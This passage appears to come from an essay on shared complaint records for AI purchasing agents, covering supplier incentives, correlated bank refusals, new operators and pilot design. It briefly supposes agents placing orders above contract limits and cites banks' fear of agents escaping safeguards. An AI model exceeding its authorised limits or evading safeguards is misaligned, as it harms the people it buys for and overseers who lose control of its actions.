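The supplier could put the complaint in the prompt, but it would be more reliable to retrain the agent, have ordinary software block orders above the contract limit, or withdraw the agent. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that some banks are already restricting their own agents because they fear the agents could escape safeguards. Operators can therefore have reasons to act even without a public record.

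Whether a complaint adds enough pressure depends on how easily the supplier can escape it. Suppose that software to block excessive orders costs $2,000 a year and prevents one violation a year, and that one violation in five reaches the record. The table uses the costs from the earlier example of an identity reset:

| The supplier's cheapest response to a complaint | Cost of a recorded complaint | Expected cost per violation | Does the software pay for itself? |
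|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old identity | $18,000 | $3,600 | Yes |
| Start again with 51 days of probation | $10,700 | $2,140 | Barely |
| Switch to a spare agent | $800 | $160 | No |

Even if every violation were recorded, a supplier with a spare agent would lose only $800 each time. Stopping such a supplier from switching to the spare matters more than improving the reporting.

Operators might also respond in ways that make the record less accurate. The supplier could stop buying from merchants that file complaints, or offer refunds in return for silence. Complaints would then fall without any drop in violations.

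### When every bank refuses the same agent

Wide use of one record would make its mistakes more harmful. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 5% of honest agents. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given honest agent is about one in ten trillion. If they all follow the same record, they refuse the same 5%, and those agents can't use any of the ten banks, even though each bank makes as many mistakes as it would if it judged independently.

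Banks may also refuse an agent because they expect other banks to refuse it. *Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2011) found this among Argentine lenders. When the country's credit register began to publish lenders' negative assessments of more firms, lenders cut credit even to firms they had learned nothing new about, because they expected other lenders to react to the bad news. More firms got into financial difficulty as a result. A bank could likewise cut the supplier's credit because of the wholesaler's complaint, even if it thought the complaint was trivial.

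Banks could reduce this danger by setting their own thresholds and reading the evidence before refusing an agent. A person at the bank could also review any agent that several other banks had refused, since those refusals may all come from the same complaint.

New operators have no history to show. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested a remedy for this problem on an online job site by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers for short data-entry jobs and publishing evaluations of them. Inexperienced workers who got one of these jobs later found more work and earned more than similar workers who did not. A trade association could do the same for agents by paying for a new operator's first hundred supervised purchases, though it would have to stop established operators from posing as new ones.

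Even a flawed record might let in honest agents that a total ban would exclude. RBC's policy excludes all personal agents, even those with long, clean histories. A record's effect on access therefore depends on whether a bank would otherwise accept most agents or none.

### What a pilot should measure

A pilot should measure separately whether banks make better decisions and whether operators take more care. The organisers would first randomly assign operators to a group whose complaints banks can read or a group whose complaints stay sealed, and tell each operator which group it is in. Then, for operators in the first group, the bank would see the record for a randomly chosen half of payments.

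A difference in violations between the two groups of operators would show the effect on conduct. A difference in losses between payments with and without the record would show whether it helps the bank. The organisers should measure:

- violations per 1,000 purchases, which auditors would count from contracts and orders because complaints may dry up
- how often the bank opened the record, and how often it then changed its decision
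- the share of the violations merchants noticed that they also reported
- whether operators responded to complaints by fixing, restricting, withdrawing or renaming their agents
- how many honest agents one bank refused, how many every bank refused, and how many of these belonged to new operators

If violations fell from 10 to 8 per 1,000 purchases, the organisers would need about 35,000 purchases in each group for a good chance of detecting the change. That assumes violations are independent, but one badly written prompt can cause hundreds of them, so 200 operators with a few hundred purchases each would provide much better evidence than two operators with 35,000 each.

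The pilot should also continue for several months after the first complaints expire. If operators become careless again once banks can no longer see their old violations, the improvement depended on the record rather than on a lasting repair.
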